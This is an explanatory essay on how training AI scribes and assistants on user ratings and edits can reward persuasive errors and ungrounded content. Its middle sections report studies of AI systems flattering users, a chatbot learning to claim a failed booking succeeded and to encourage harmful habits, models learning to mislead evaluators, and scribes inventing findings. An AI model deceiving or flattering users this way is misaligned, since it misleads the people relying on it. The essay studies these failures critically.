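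A hospital would have trouble acting on the larger study because the researchers did not disclose which vendors' scribes they tested. Abridge's contract for US government customers also restricts them from sharing their own evaluations. Buyers can readily find out whether their doctors like a scribe and how it affects revenue, but they have much less information about how its accuracy compares with that of competing scribes. Even a hospital that cared most about accuracy might therefore renew its contract for one of the least accurate scribes on the market.

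## Why user approval rewards persuasive and agreeable answers

Some developers measure user approval and also train their models to earn it. This training may make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

This worry combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that users already prefer some answers that are convincing but wrong. The second is that training on those preferences makes a model produce more of them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because users also prefer many answers that really are better, and training could mostly reinforce those. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from general chatbots, which have far more public data than tools for medicine or law.

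### Answers that look better than they are

Citations are a good test of the first claim, because they make an answer look reliable whether or not the source supports it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. In seven weeks they collected about 12,000 votes. They then estimated how features of the answers relate to the votes, using a model of the form

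$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\!\left(s_A-s_B+\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k\right)$$

where σ is the same function as in preference training, s is the general strength of each AI system, and Δₖ is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length. The coefficient wₖ measures how strongly the feature goes with winning.

For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited web page with the claim it was meant to support. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations goes with a 57.2% chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and the same lead in irrelevant citations goes with a 56.7% chance (coefficient 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

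This is good evidence that voters rarely check citations, but weaker evidence that they prefer wrong answers, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. The results are also correlational, so answers with many citations may have been better in ways nobody measured. The votes weren't arbitrary either. In a sample of 100, expert annotators agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither side called a tie, compared with 50% by chance.

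Researchers seem less impressed by long lists of references. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two sets of votes on AI answers to scientific questions. One had 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and the other had 169 judged by annotators with PhD-level training. In both, the judges preferred fewer citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points in the large set and 6.5 in the small one. The judges also preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, by 1.8 and 11.7 points respectively.

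The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues measured the range of sources with

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations spread evenly over five sources score 2.3, while ten citations to a single source score 0. Because the analysis holds this score fixed, an extra citation often just repeats a source the answer has already used, and it is easy to see why a reader would find that tiresome. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources an answer cited, so a higher count could mean that the system had found more material. In the larger scientific dataset, both answers drew on the same retrieved papers, which removes that advantage.

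The judges were different too, as they were specialists with access to the cited sources. In the smaller dataset, they also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list. But a reader can spot a missing reference without opening the sources. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the sources supported the claims, so we don't know whether specialists would notice the irrelevant citations that the public seems to miss.

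*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tests the first claim more directly by comparing what people prefer with what helps them. In the study, 126 people answered mathematics and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models, with two plans for each of 300 questions. Users first said which plan they thought would help more, then worked through one chosen at random. The researchers recorded whether users answered correctly and how long they took, and adjusted for differences in skill between them.

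The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Individual users also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked. They tended to favour shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. For a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit". That plan misled several people, while everyone who used the less popular plan, which was to find his "major films", got the answer.

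These results probably understate how well people can judge. Each plan had only about seven users, so the researchers must sometimes have mislabelled which of the two was more helpful, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. They had also screened out the bad plans, which users would have found easiest to reject. The study still shows that a preference between two reasonable-looking texts can contain very little information about which will work better.

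The timing of a developer's request for feedback also matters. These users gave their preferences before trying the plan, much as someone might rate a research report after skimming it. A lawyer who has already relied on a memo in a negotiation knows more about its quality, but few people go back to leave a rating at that point.

### Drafts that change the user's mind

Drafts can change users' opinions as well as match them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people answered a social media post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations arguing for one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most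 of the people who used the assistant didn't notice that it was biased.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study on more contentious topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In its two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* again found that opinions moved towards the assistant's position, both in the text and in a later survey. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. Suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same side, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, perhaps because people felt they were writing the views themselves.

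This complicates acceptance as a signal. Let v be the opinion a user would have formed alone, m the position in the draft, and k the share of the gap that reading the draft closes. The disagreement left for the user to correct is then

$$(1-k)\,\lvert m-v\rvert$$

Suppose a doctor would have put the chance of a diagnosis at 40%, and the draft's wording implies 80%. If reading the draft moves the doctor a quarter of the way toward that figure, their estimate rises to 50% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. A doctor who edits only when the gap exceeds 35 points will then leave the draft alone. The doctor accepts the draft sincerely, but partly because reading it changed their estimate, and this happens whether the draft is right or wrong.

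Nobody has shown that k is close to a quarter for clinical notes. The experiments dealt with social questions on which many people have no settled view, and a doctor who remembers which knee hurt is unlikely to change their mind because a draft says otherwise. The effect is more plausible for matters of judgement, such as how likely a diagnosis is or how strong a legal argument is. The effect would also undermine the proofs by Misra and colleagues, which assume that users bring a stable preference to each draft.

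### What selection does to a useful signal

Even if users sometimes prefer wrong answers, approval can still be a decent sign of quality overall. The second claim is about what happens when a developer uses it as a target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model learned from people's choices. If r(x, y) is the reward for text y given input x, the ideal result of this training is

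$$p_\lambda(y \mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where p_ref is the original model, λ is the strength of the optimisation (the inverse of the β that penalised drift in the earlier formulas), and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes each possible output more or less common according to its reward. Now let g be 1 for outputs with some bad trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 for the rest. The share of outputs with that trait changes by

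$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\lambda r}\right)}{Z}$$

A trait spreads if it is positively correlated with e^{λr} across the original model's outputs, where r is the reward. When λ is small, this depends on whether outputs with the trait have a higher average reward than those without it. When λ is large, it depends mostly on the few outputs with the highest rewards. A bad trait can therefore spread despite a low average reward, as long as its most successful examples earn higher rewards than all other outputs.

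Suppose 70% of a model's drafts are correct and have an 80% chance of user approval. Another 25% have obvious errors and a 30% chance of approval. The remaining 5% also contain an error but are so fluent and confident that they have a 90% chance. Approval is a good signal here, since correct drafts average 80% and wrong ones 40%. Now suppose the developer generates several drafts for each task and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval.

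| Drafts to choose from | Average approval | Chosen drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 30% |
| 2 | 78% | 16% |
| 4 | 82% | 19% |
| 16 | 86% | 56% |
| 64 | 90% | 96% |

Choosing the better of two drafts nearly halves the share of wrong ones. With more drafts to choose from, approval keeps rising while the chosen drafts get worse, so a developer who saw only the approval figures in the middle column would have no reason to stop adding drafts. Approval is informative at first because it separates correct drafts from obviously bad ones. Once the obviously bad drafts are gone, the remaining differences in approval come from persuasiveness, and in this example the most persuasive drafts are wrong.

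Real training rarely goes as far as the last row, partly because of the penalty on drift. The result also depends on the original model making some persuasive errors. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has very little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief. In their computational experiments, however, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

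### Two chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of training on user signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, the "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so these reactions are even rarer than the thumbs on research reports. The researchers chose this signal because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week.

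Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would add a heart, called a Love reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn Love reactions, so this tested the reward model only on ordinary outputs.

The researchers then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight of the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the system generated four candidate replies and learned from the best one. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

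| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per 100,000 replies (approximate) | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score from a separate reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The second figure is reliable, but the first is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

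The goodbyes arose because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data. People tend to react at the end of a conversation that has gone well, so the hearts were not evidence that saying goodbye made the conversation better. Similarly, if thorough visits tend to end with a follow-up plan and also produce notes that doctors like, training a clinical scribe on ratings might teach it to add follow-up plans that nobody mentioned.

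Han and colleagues found that love and helpfulness generally went together, yet the helpfulness score fell as the weight on love increased. This looks like the loss of correlation described above, but the researchers say that giving more of the training to one goal leaves less for the others, so helpfulness may have fallen partly because it received less training. The score is also a reward model's prediction, and nobody asked users whether the new versions helped them less.

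The researchers didn't measure whether the replies in the experiment became less accurate. They did find that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which are very different from professional tasks such as writing a discharge summary.

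OpenAI had a more public failure a few months earlier. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

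This case is evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy, though people often cite it as proof that such training makes a model sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the problem they caused.

Other developers may learn more from the failure of the checks before release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage patterns compared well with those for the old model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The trial couldn't work as an independent check because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model. A scribe company that trains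 on star ratings and then compares versions by star ratings would have the same problem.

### Experiments on misleading users

Researchers were already concerned about this effect in 2024, when two groups tried to induce or detect it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave poor feedback when they heard about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

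In another setting, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them while giving sensible advice to everyone else, even when these users made up only 2% of the total. Its average behaviour looked fine, and standard sycophancy tests often showed little change. Using another AI system to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

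The researchers set these users up to react badly to honesty, so the experiment shows the effect of training with such users but not how common they are. The booking example is the closest to professional tools because the user couldn't see the fault. Similarly, a research assistant that fails to open a paper could either admit it, which the user wouldn't welcome, or produce a plausible summary.

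In the second study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although the work was hardly any more correct. The evaluators also became worse at catching mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the models' training and 65.1% after it.

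For a while this was the best evidence for the second claim, but it has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

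Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it flat. This is only a partial refutation, because they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other experiments. They still believe that training on *user* feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-wrote the simulated-user study. But the new result is encouraging, because being correct may well be the easiest way to win approval when a model can find the right answer and the reward model has the information to recognise it.

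In professional tools, the model may lack facts it needs, and the reward may have no way to check them. An AI scribe working from audio has no record of what a doctor felt during a silent examination, and a reward model trained on star ratings may receive the draft without the recording. Chandna and colleagues treat such gaps as a bug, but they could be a normal feature of these products. When both gaps are present, training rewards little besides sounding right.

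### How much of the bias comes from users

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a rather weak preference for agreeable answers in three public datasets. That preference should be strong if users' preferences are the source of sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

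Much of this preference was reasonable, because the better answer to a true claim will usually agree with it. Among claims that called for correction, the results differed sharply between datasets. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. So the preference depends heavily on who is voting and what the developer has asked them to judge.

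This weakens the simple account in which people reward flattery and models learn it. It doesn't settle whether models learn flattery from these preferences, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preferences without training a model on them. Shapira and colleagues' result also means that a small average gap can be misleading when optimisation is strong and the highest-rated answers are unusually agreeable.

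Sycophancy can also come from the written criteria that many developers have a language model use to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

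Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, with no further training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A research tool that stores a scientist's interests and past questions could therefore become more agreeable even if its developer never trained it on ratings.

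### From chatbots to professional tools

None of these studies trained a tool for doctors, lawyers or researchers on its own users' signals and then counted the errors. The size of the effect in professional work is therefore unknown, and any estimate has to be based on how professional users and their tasks differ from those in the studies.

Experts should catch more errors than members of the public, leaving fewer persuasive errors for training to reward. In the invented example, suppose expert readers cut the share of drafts with persuasive errors from 5% to 1%. Choosing among 16 drafts would then give a wrong one about 15% of the time instead of 56%. With 64 drafts, the error rate would still be 47%. Expertise makes approval a safer target, but the benefit shrinks as optimisation gets stronger, because selection favours the errors that experts miss.

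Unlike chatbot users, professionals have a reason to check a draft because they can be held liable for its errors. A persuasive draft weakens that reason by making errors seem unlikely. Liability may also encourage a different kind of agreeable writing. A doctor worried about being sued might give higher ratings to notes with plenty of hedging and standard warnings, and a model trained on those ratings could add them where they don't belong.

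Time pressure, however, can make users more likely to approve wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for one answer and a bonus for getting it right, while many doctors have less time than that for a note between patients. Pooling the views of many hurried users won't solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share the same working conditions may make correlated mistakes, which the usual check of whether raters agree won't reveal. If every doctor in a clinic skims notes at the end of the day, they may all approve the same kinds of error.

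How much user approval rewards flattery depends at least as much on the task as on the user. A scribe mostly has to record what happened, and the doctor usually wants the same, so there is less room for flattery than in a conversation. The doctor can still like a note because it is tidy, confident or good for billing. Research and legal tools are closer to chatbots because people often come to them with a view they hope to support. A lawyer might ask for cases that favour a client, and a scientist might ask why a treatment works when the evidence suggests that it doesn't. An answer that gives them what they asked for and leaves out the contrary evidence could easily earn a thumbs up. Hou and colleagues' study of specialists is the nearest thing to direct evidence on such users. The specialists were harder to impress with large numbers of citations, but nobody tested whether they would rate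 an answer more highly for agreeing with them.

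## How users' errors enter the training data

Training on ratings pushes a model towards text that users like, while training on final texts pushes it towards text that users wrote or left unchanged. Some of that text is false, and some is true but still teaches the model something harmful.

### Four routes into the data

The simplest way for an error to enter the training data is for the user to miss it in the model's draft. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish report on AI translation, describes a legal translator who found that a machine had translated "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester". A lawyer in a hurry might have filed that wording, and a model fine-tuned on the filed version would have learned it as a correct translation. The training would then reinforce a mistake the model already tended to make.

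Errors that users miss do less damage in preference training because they appear in both the draft and the final text. Text before the first edit contributes the same amount to both versions' log-probabilities, so its contribution cancels exactly. Unchanged text after the first edit cancels only roughly, since the probability of each word depends on the words before it.

Users also make false corrections. Suppose a patient takes 25 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, and the draft says so. The doctor, thinking of another patient, changes the dose to 50 mg. Preference training handles this case badly, because it pairs the draft with the edited version and explicitly labels the wrong dose as better. Such labels may not be rare. When physicians edited notes written by Google's g-AMIE, they made the diagnosis worse about three times as often as they made it better.

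Errors can enter in a third way, when a user adds true information that the model had no evidence for. For example, a doctor examines a patient's abdomen in silence and later types "liver edge palpable" into the note. The finding is correct and belongs in the record, but nothing in the recorded conversation indicated it.

The model can learn one person's habit as a general rule. In English law, the words "without prejudice" on a genuine settlement letter usually prevent it from being used as evidence in court. A lawyer who mostly negotiates settlements might add them to nearly every draft. If that lawyer is one of the tool's heaviest users, the model may start adding the phrase to other lawyers' drafts, including formal demands that their clients will later want to show a judge.

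Models can pick up individual habits from very little data. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people labelled social media posts with the help of a model's suggestions. For some of these people, the researchers kept updating a separate model with each person's labels. After 40 labels, each personal model labelled at least ten posts differently from the original model. Learning individual habits is useful if the tool keeps a separate model for each user, but a problem if everyone shares one.

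### Why a true addition teaches a model to invent

Suppose 100 visits look identical to a scribe. Each patient reports mild stomach pain, and nobody mentions an examination aloud. After 70 of the visits, the doctor types "abdomen soft, non-tender". After 20, the doctor types that the abdomen is tender. In the other 10, the doctor does no examination and adds nothing.

The inputs are the same, so the model has to give the same probabilities every time. Call them a for a soft abdomen, b for a tender one and c for no statement. Fine-tuning on the final texts then minimises

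$$-\left(0.7\log a+0.2\log b+0.1\log c\right)$$

which is smallest when a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The model has learned how often doctors report a soft abdomen, but it can't learn which patients have one. If it always writes the likeliest text, it will report a soft abdomen in all 100 notes and be wrong in 30 of them, although every sentence it learned from was true.

If the doctor had described the abdomen aloud and the draft had left it out, the same edit would instead teach the model to include findings that people mention.

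If an AI scribe invents the finding that a patient's abdomen was soft, the doctor can easily miss it because it looks like a line from any other note. If the doctor signs the note, the error enters the next training set uncorrected. Some commercial scribes have invented physical examinations for telephone consultations, but nobody has shown that training on edits caused this. The models could have learned it from ordinary clinical notes.

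### How common ungrounded edits are

In a November 2026 study, Jeong and colleagues examined notes from 30,000 de-identified visits across more than 50 specialties, all documented with an ambient scribe. They focused on the assessment and plan, the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and the next steps. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed the flag in 80% of them, so an estimated 45.6% of all the notes (0.57 × 0.80) contained such an edit.

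This is a rough figure. Sixteen confirmed cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%, which puts the share of notes between 32% and 54%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that the language model didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

A Melbourne study, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, offers a partial check because the researchers had the transcripts. Clinicians made 872 additions to 248 notes. The published breakdown implies that 150 of these additions, or 17%, contained something that was not in the transcript. The share was 23% for additions to management plans and 5% for additions to the doctor's impression of what was wrong.

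That is about 0.6 ungrounded additions per note. If they were scattered at random, about 45% of notes would have at least one. The close match with Jeong and colleagues' figure is partly luck, since the Melbourne study covered other sections too and the ungrounded additions probably clustered in fewer notes. The Melbourne study also used software to judge what was in the transcript, and the vendor supplied the scribe. Still, both studies suggest that ungrounded edits are common. The Melbourne figures are also encouraging for developers, because more than four-fifths of all additions were in the transcript but missing from the scribe's draft, and the scribe could reasonably learn to include them.

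### Training on raw edits

Real clinician edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them for their training test. They started with 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records. Each admission included the notes written during the stay and the clinician's discharge summary. Three small open models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), drafted summaries from the notes.

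GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's editing. It first changed each draft's content to match the clinician's summary, then changed the style, such as headings and abbreviations. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged all of them reasonable. Clinicians' summaries often contain facts missing from the earlier notes, so GPT-5.5 copied those facts into the edited drafts. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each small model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

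The models got better at including the content that clinicians include. On MEDCON, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the medical terms in two texts match, Gemma rose from 0.229 to 0.359, Qwen from 0.253 to 0.380 and Llama from 0.290 to 0.363. The reference summaries for this test had unsupported claims removed, so the gains didn't come simply from matching invented facts.

But all three models became less faithful to the notes. On an accuracy scale from 1 to 5, Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Llama from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94. The share of Qwen's claims that the notes supported fell from 90% to 75%, while the average length of its summaries grew from 109 words to 280. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the average summary contained about six times as many unsupported claims.

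Eight nurse practitioners compared the two models' summaries for ten of the admissions. They judged the original model's summary better grounded in eight cases and the fine-tuned model's in two. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the automatic scores. Fine-tuning made the summaries much more similar to clinicians' own, so a developer who measured only that similarity would have released the less grounded model.

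Most of the harm seems to come from the gap between what clinicians know and what the model receives, rather than from GPT-5.5's style of editing. The researchers also fine-tuned the models directly on summaries that clinicians had written, with no draft and no simulated editor, and groundedness still fell for every model on every measure.

The simulated edits were much heavier than real ones, though. They nearly doubled the average length of Gemma's drafts, from 192 words to 369, while the physicians in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a note. In Llama's training data, about 28% of the edits were ungrounded, or roughly seven per summary. Real edits would give a scribe far fewer ungrounded changes to learn from, so its accuracy would probably fall by less.

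### Undoing the ungrounded edits

Jeong and colleagues also tested a remedy. A tagger built on GPT-5.5 receives the draft, the final text and all the notes that the model had. It splits the changes into atomic edits and judges whether each one changes clinical content, whether the notes support it, and whether most clinicians would make it or it is a personal preference. The system then undoes the clinical edits that the notes don't support, by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back original wording. The developer trains on the result. This keeps the useful edits in a final text, whereas discarding every text with an unsupported edit would lose nearly half of the data if the 45% estimate is right.

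For Qwen, the researchers also tried undoing only some of the ungrounded edits, chosen at random.

| What Qwen was trained on | Match with clinicians' terms (0–1) | Claims the notes support | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (original model) | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| Three-quarters undone | 0.376 | 83% | 2.72 |
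| All undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Undoing the ungrounded edits reversed most of the loss in accuracy and barely reduced the match with clinicians' terms. Gemma became more accurate than before any training, at 3.16 compared with 2.32. Nurse practitioners compared the filtered models with the originals and found the filtered models better grounded in three admissions, equal in six and worse in one.

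These are good results, but the filtered Qwen model's summaries are still twice as long as the original model's, and 12% of their claims are unsupported, compared with 10% for the original. A doctor would probably have more than twice as many unsupported claims to find in each summary.

The filter also depends heavily on how many ungrounded edits the tagger catches. Undoing three-quarters of them recovered only a little over half of the accuracy that undoing all of them did. The tagger agreed with experts 75% of the time on whether an edit changed clinical content, and 78% of the time on whether the notes supported it (for Gemma's drafts). These judgements are hard for people too, and the clinicians were unanimous on whether the notes supported a claim only 63% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

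The tagger agreed with experts on whether an edit was general or personal 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. A stricter version of the filter also undid the edits tagged as personal. Nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries better grounded than the original model's in five admissions and worse in four. So the study doesn't offer a reliable way to keep personal habits out of the training data.

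These results come from small models and one kind of document. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, which would benefit from a safe way to train on its customers' edits, and outsiders can't check the 30,000 real notes. However, their main result is a warning against the easiest way of using that data, which isn't what one would expect if they were promoting the company's interests.

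The filter should also undo some false corrections. If the patient's metoprolol dose is 25 mg in the transcript, the change to 50 mg has no support. But the filter can't find errors that the user left in place, because it examines only edits.

The filter could even restore an error. Suppose a draft contains an invented dose of 500 mg, and the doctor changes it to the correct 750 mg after calling the pharmacy. Because the notes mention neither figure, the tagger may well label the edit ungrounded, and the filter would then restore the invented dose. Deleting the dose altogether would be safer.

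### Errors in signed records

The best count of errors that remain in notes after doctors sign them comes from an older technology, speech recognition. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

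| Version of the note | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 209 | 138 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 129 | 32 | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 92 | 17 | 21 |

Human review removed 96% of the clinically significant errors, but transcriptionists removed nearly all of those. Physicians reduced the number that reached them from 41 to 21, and removed only 27% of the less important errors. This fits the argument that professionals look hardest for the mistakes that matter, but the physicians still signed off on about half of the serious errors they were given.

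In one case, a physician dictated an order for 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The speech software dropped "PRN", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the physician signed a note that said to give the drug every four hours whether or not the patient needed it. Nothing in the signed text shows that a word is missing, so a model trained on it would learn the order as if it were correct.

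The true number of errors was probably higher. Each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found, even though finding errors was their whole task. Comparison with the recording also can't reveal mistakes the physician made in the dictation itself. AI scribes make different errors, since they summarise a conversation instead of transcribing a dictation, so these figures are only a rough guide to the errors in their notes.

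An error in a signed note can spread well beyond that note. Sorin and Klang point out that referrals, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools all draw on signed notes. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. If it leaves out the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why. Their article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens. They call for studies that follow individual errors from the visit through later notes and orders.

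Reuse also creates a problem for filtering, because old notes become part of the context for new drafts. Suppose a doctor signs a note with a wrong dose in March. In June, the model reads that note and repeats the dose, which is now grounded in the record. If the doctor then corrects the dose using the label on the patient's pill bottle, the tagger will find that the record supports the draft and contradicts the correction, and the filter will undo the correction. Each note that repeats the wrong dose makes it look better supported.

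### Errors over several rounds of training

A company that trains each new model on its users' final texts creates a loop. Let e be the error rate of the drafts, for example the share of statements that are wrong. Users remove a fraction d of these errors, the detection rate, and add new errors at a rate u. If the next model makes errors at the same rate as its training data, then

$$e_{\text{next}}=(1-d)\,e+u$$

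Errors fall from one round to the next only if users remove more than they add, that is, if de is greater than u. The rate stops changing when the two are equal, at e = u/d. After n rounds, the remaining distance from that level is

$$e_n-\frac{u}{d}=(1-d)^n\left(e_0-\frac{u}{d}\right)$$

Suppose 10% of statements are wrong at the start and users add errors at a rate of 2%. The table below shows what happens if users catch 30% or only 10% of errors. The higher figure is roughly the share that physicians caught in the test with planted errors. In the last column, half of the errors are easy to see, and users catch 80% of them. The other half are hard to see, and users catch 5%. Users add errors of each kind at a rate of 1%.

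| Round | 30% caught | 10% caught | Half easy, half hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 12.7% | 8.4% |
| Eventually | 6.7% | 20.0% | 21.3% |

The loop lowers the error rate when users catch 30% of errors, though never below 6.7%, and makes the model steadily worse when they catch 10%. The last column is more worrying, because a developer who checked only the first retrained model would conclude that training on users' texts works very well. Errors fall by more than a fifth in the first round as the obvious ones disappear, but the hard ones keep accumulating, and the error rate eventually more than doubles.

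The loop is also less useful for better models, because a model trained on users' finished work can only become as accurate as that work. If a model gets 1% of statements wrong, and users catch 30% of those errors but add new errors at a rate of 2%, the next model is wrong 2.7% of the time, and the error rate of later models rises towards 6.7%.

For training purposes, u has to include true but ungrounded additions, because a model trained on them will learn to invent things. If false statements enter at 2% and ungrounded true ones at 5%, the loop settles at 0.07/0.3, or 23%. In principle, a filter like Jeong and colleagues' lowers this number but doesn't raise d.

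The assumption that the model reproduces the error rate of its data is a strong one. Suppose instead that training multiplies the error rate by k. The loop then settles at

$$\frac{k\,u}{1-k\,(1-d)}$$

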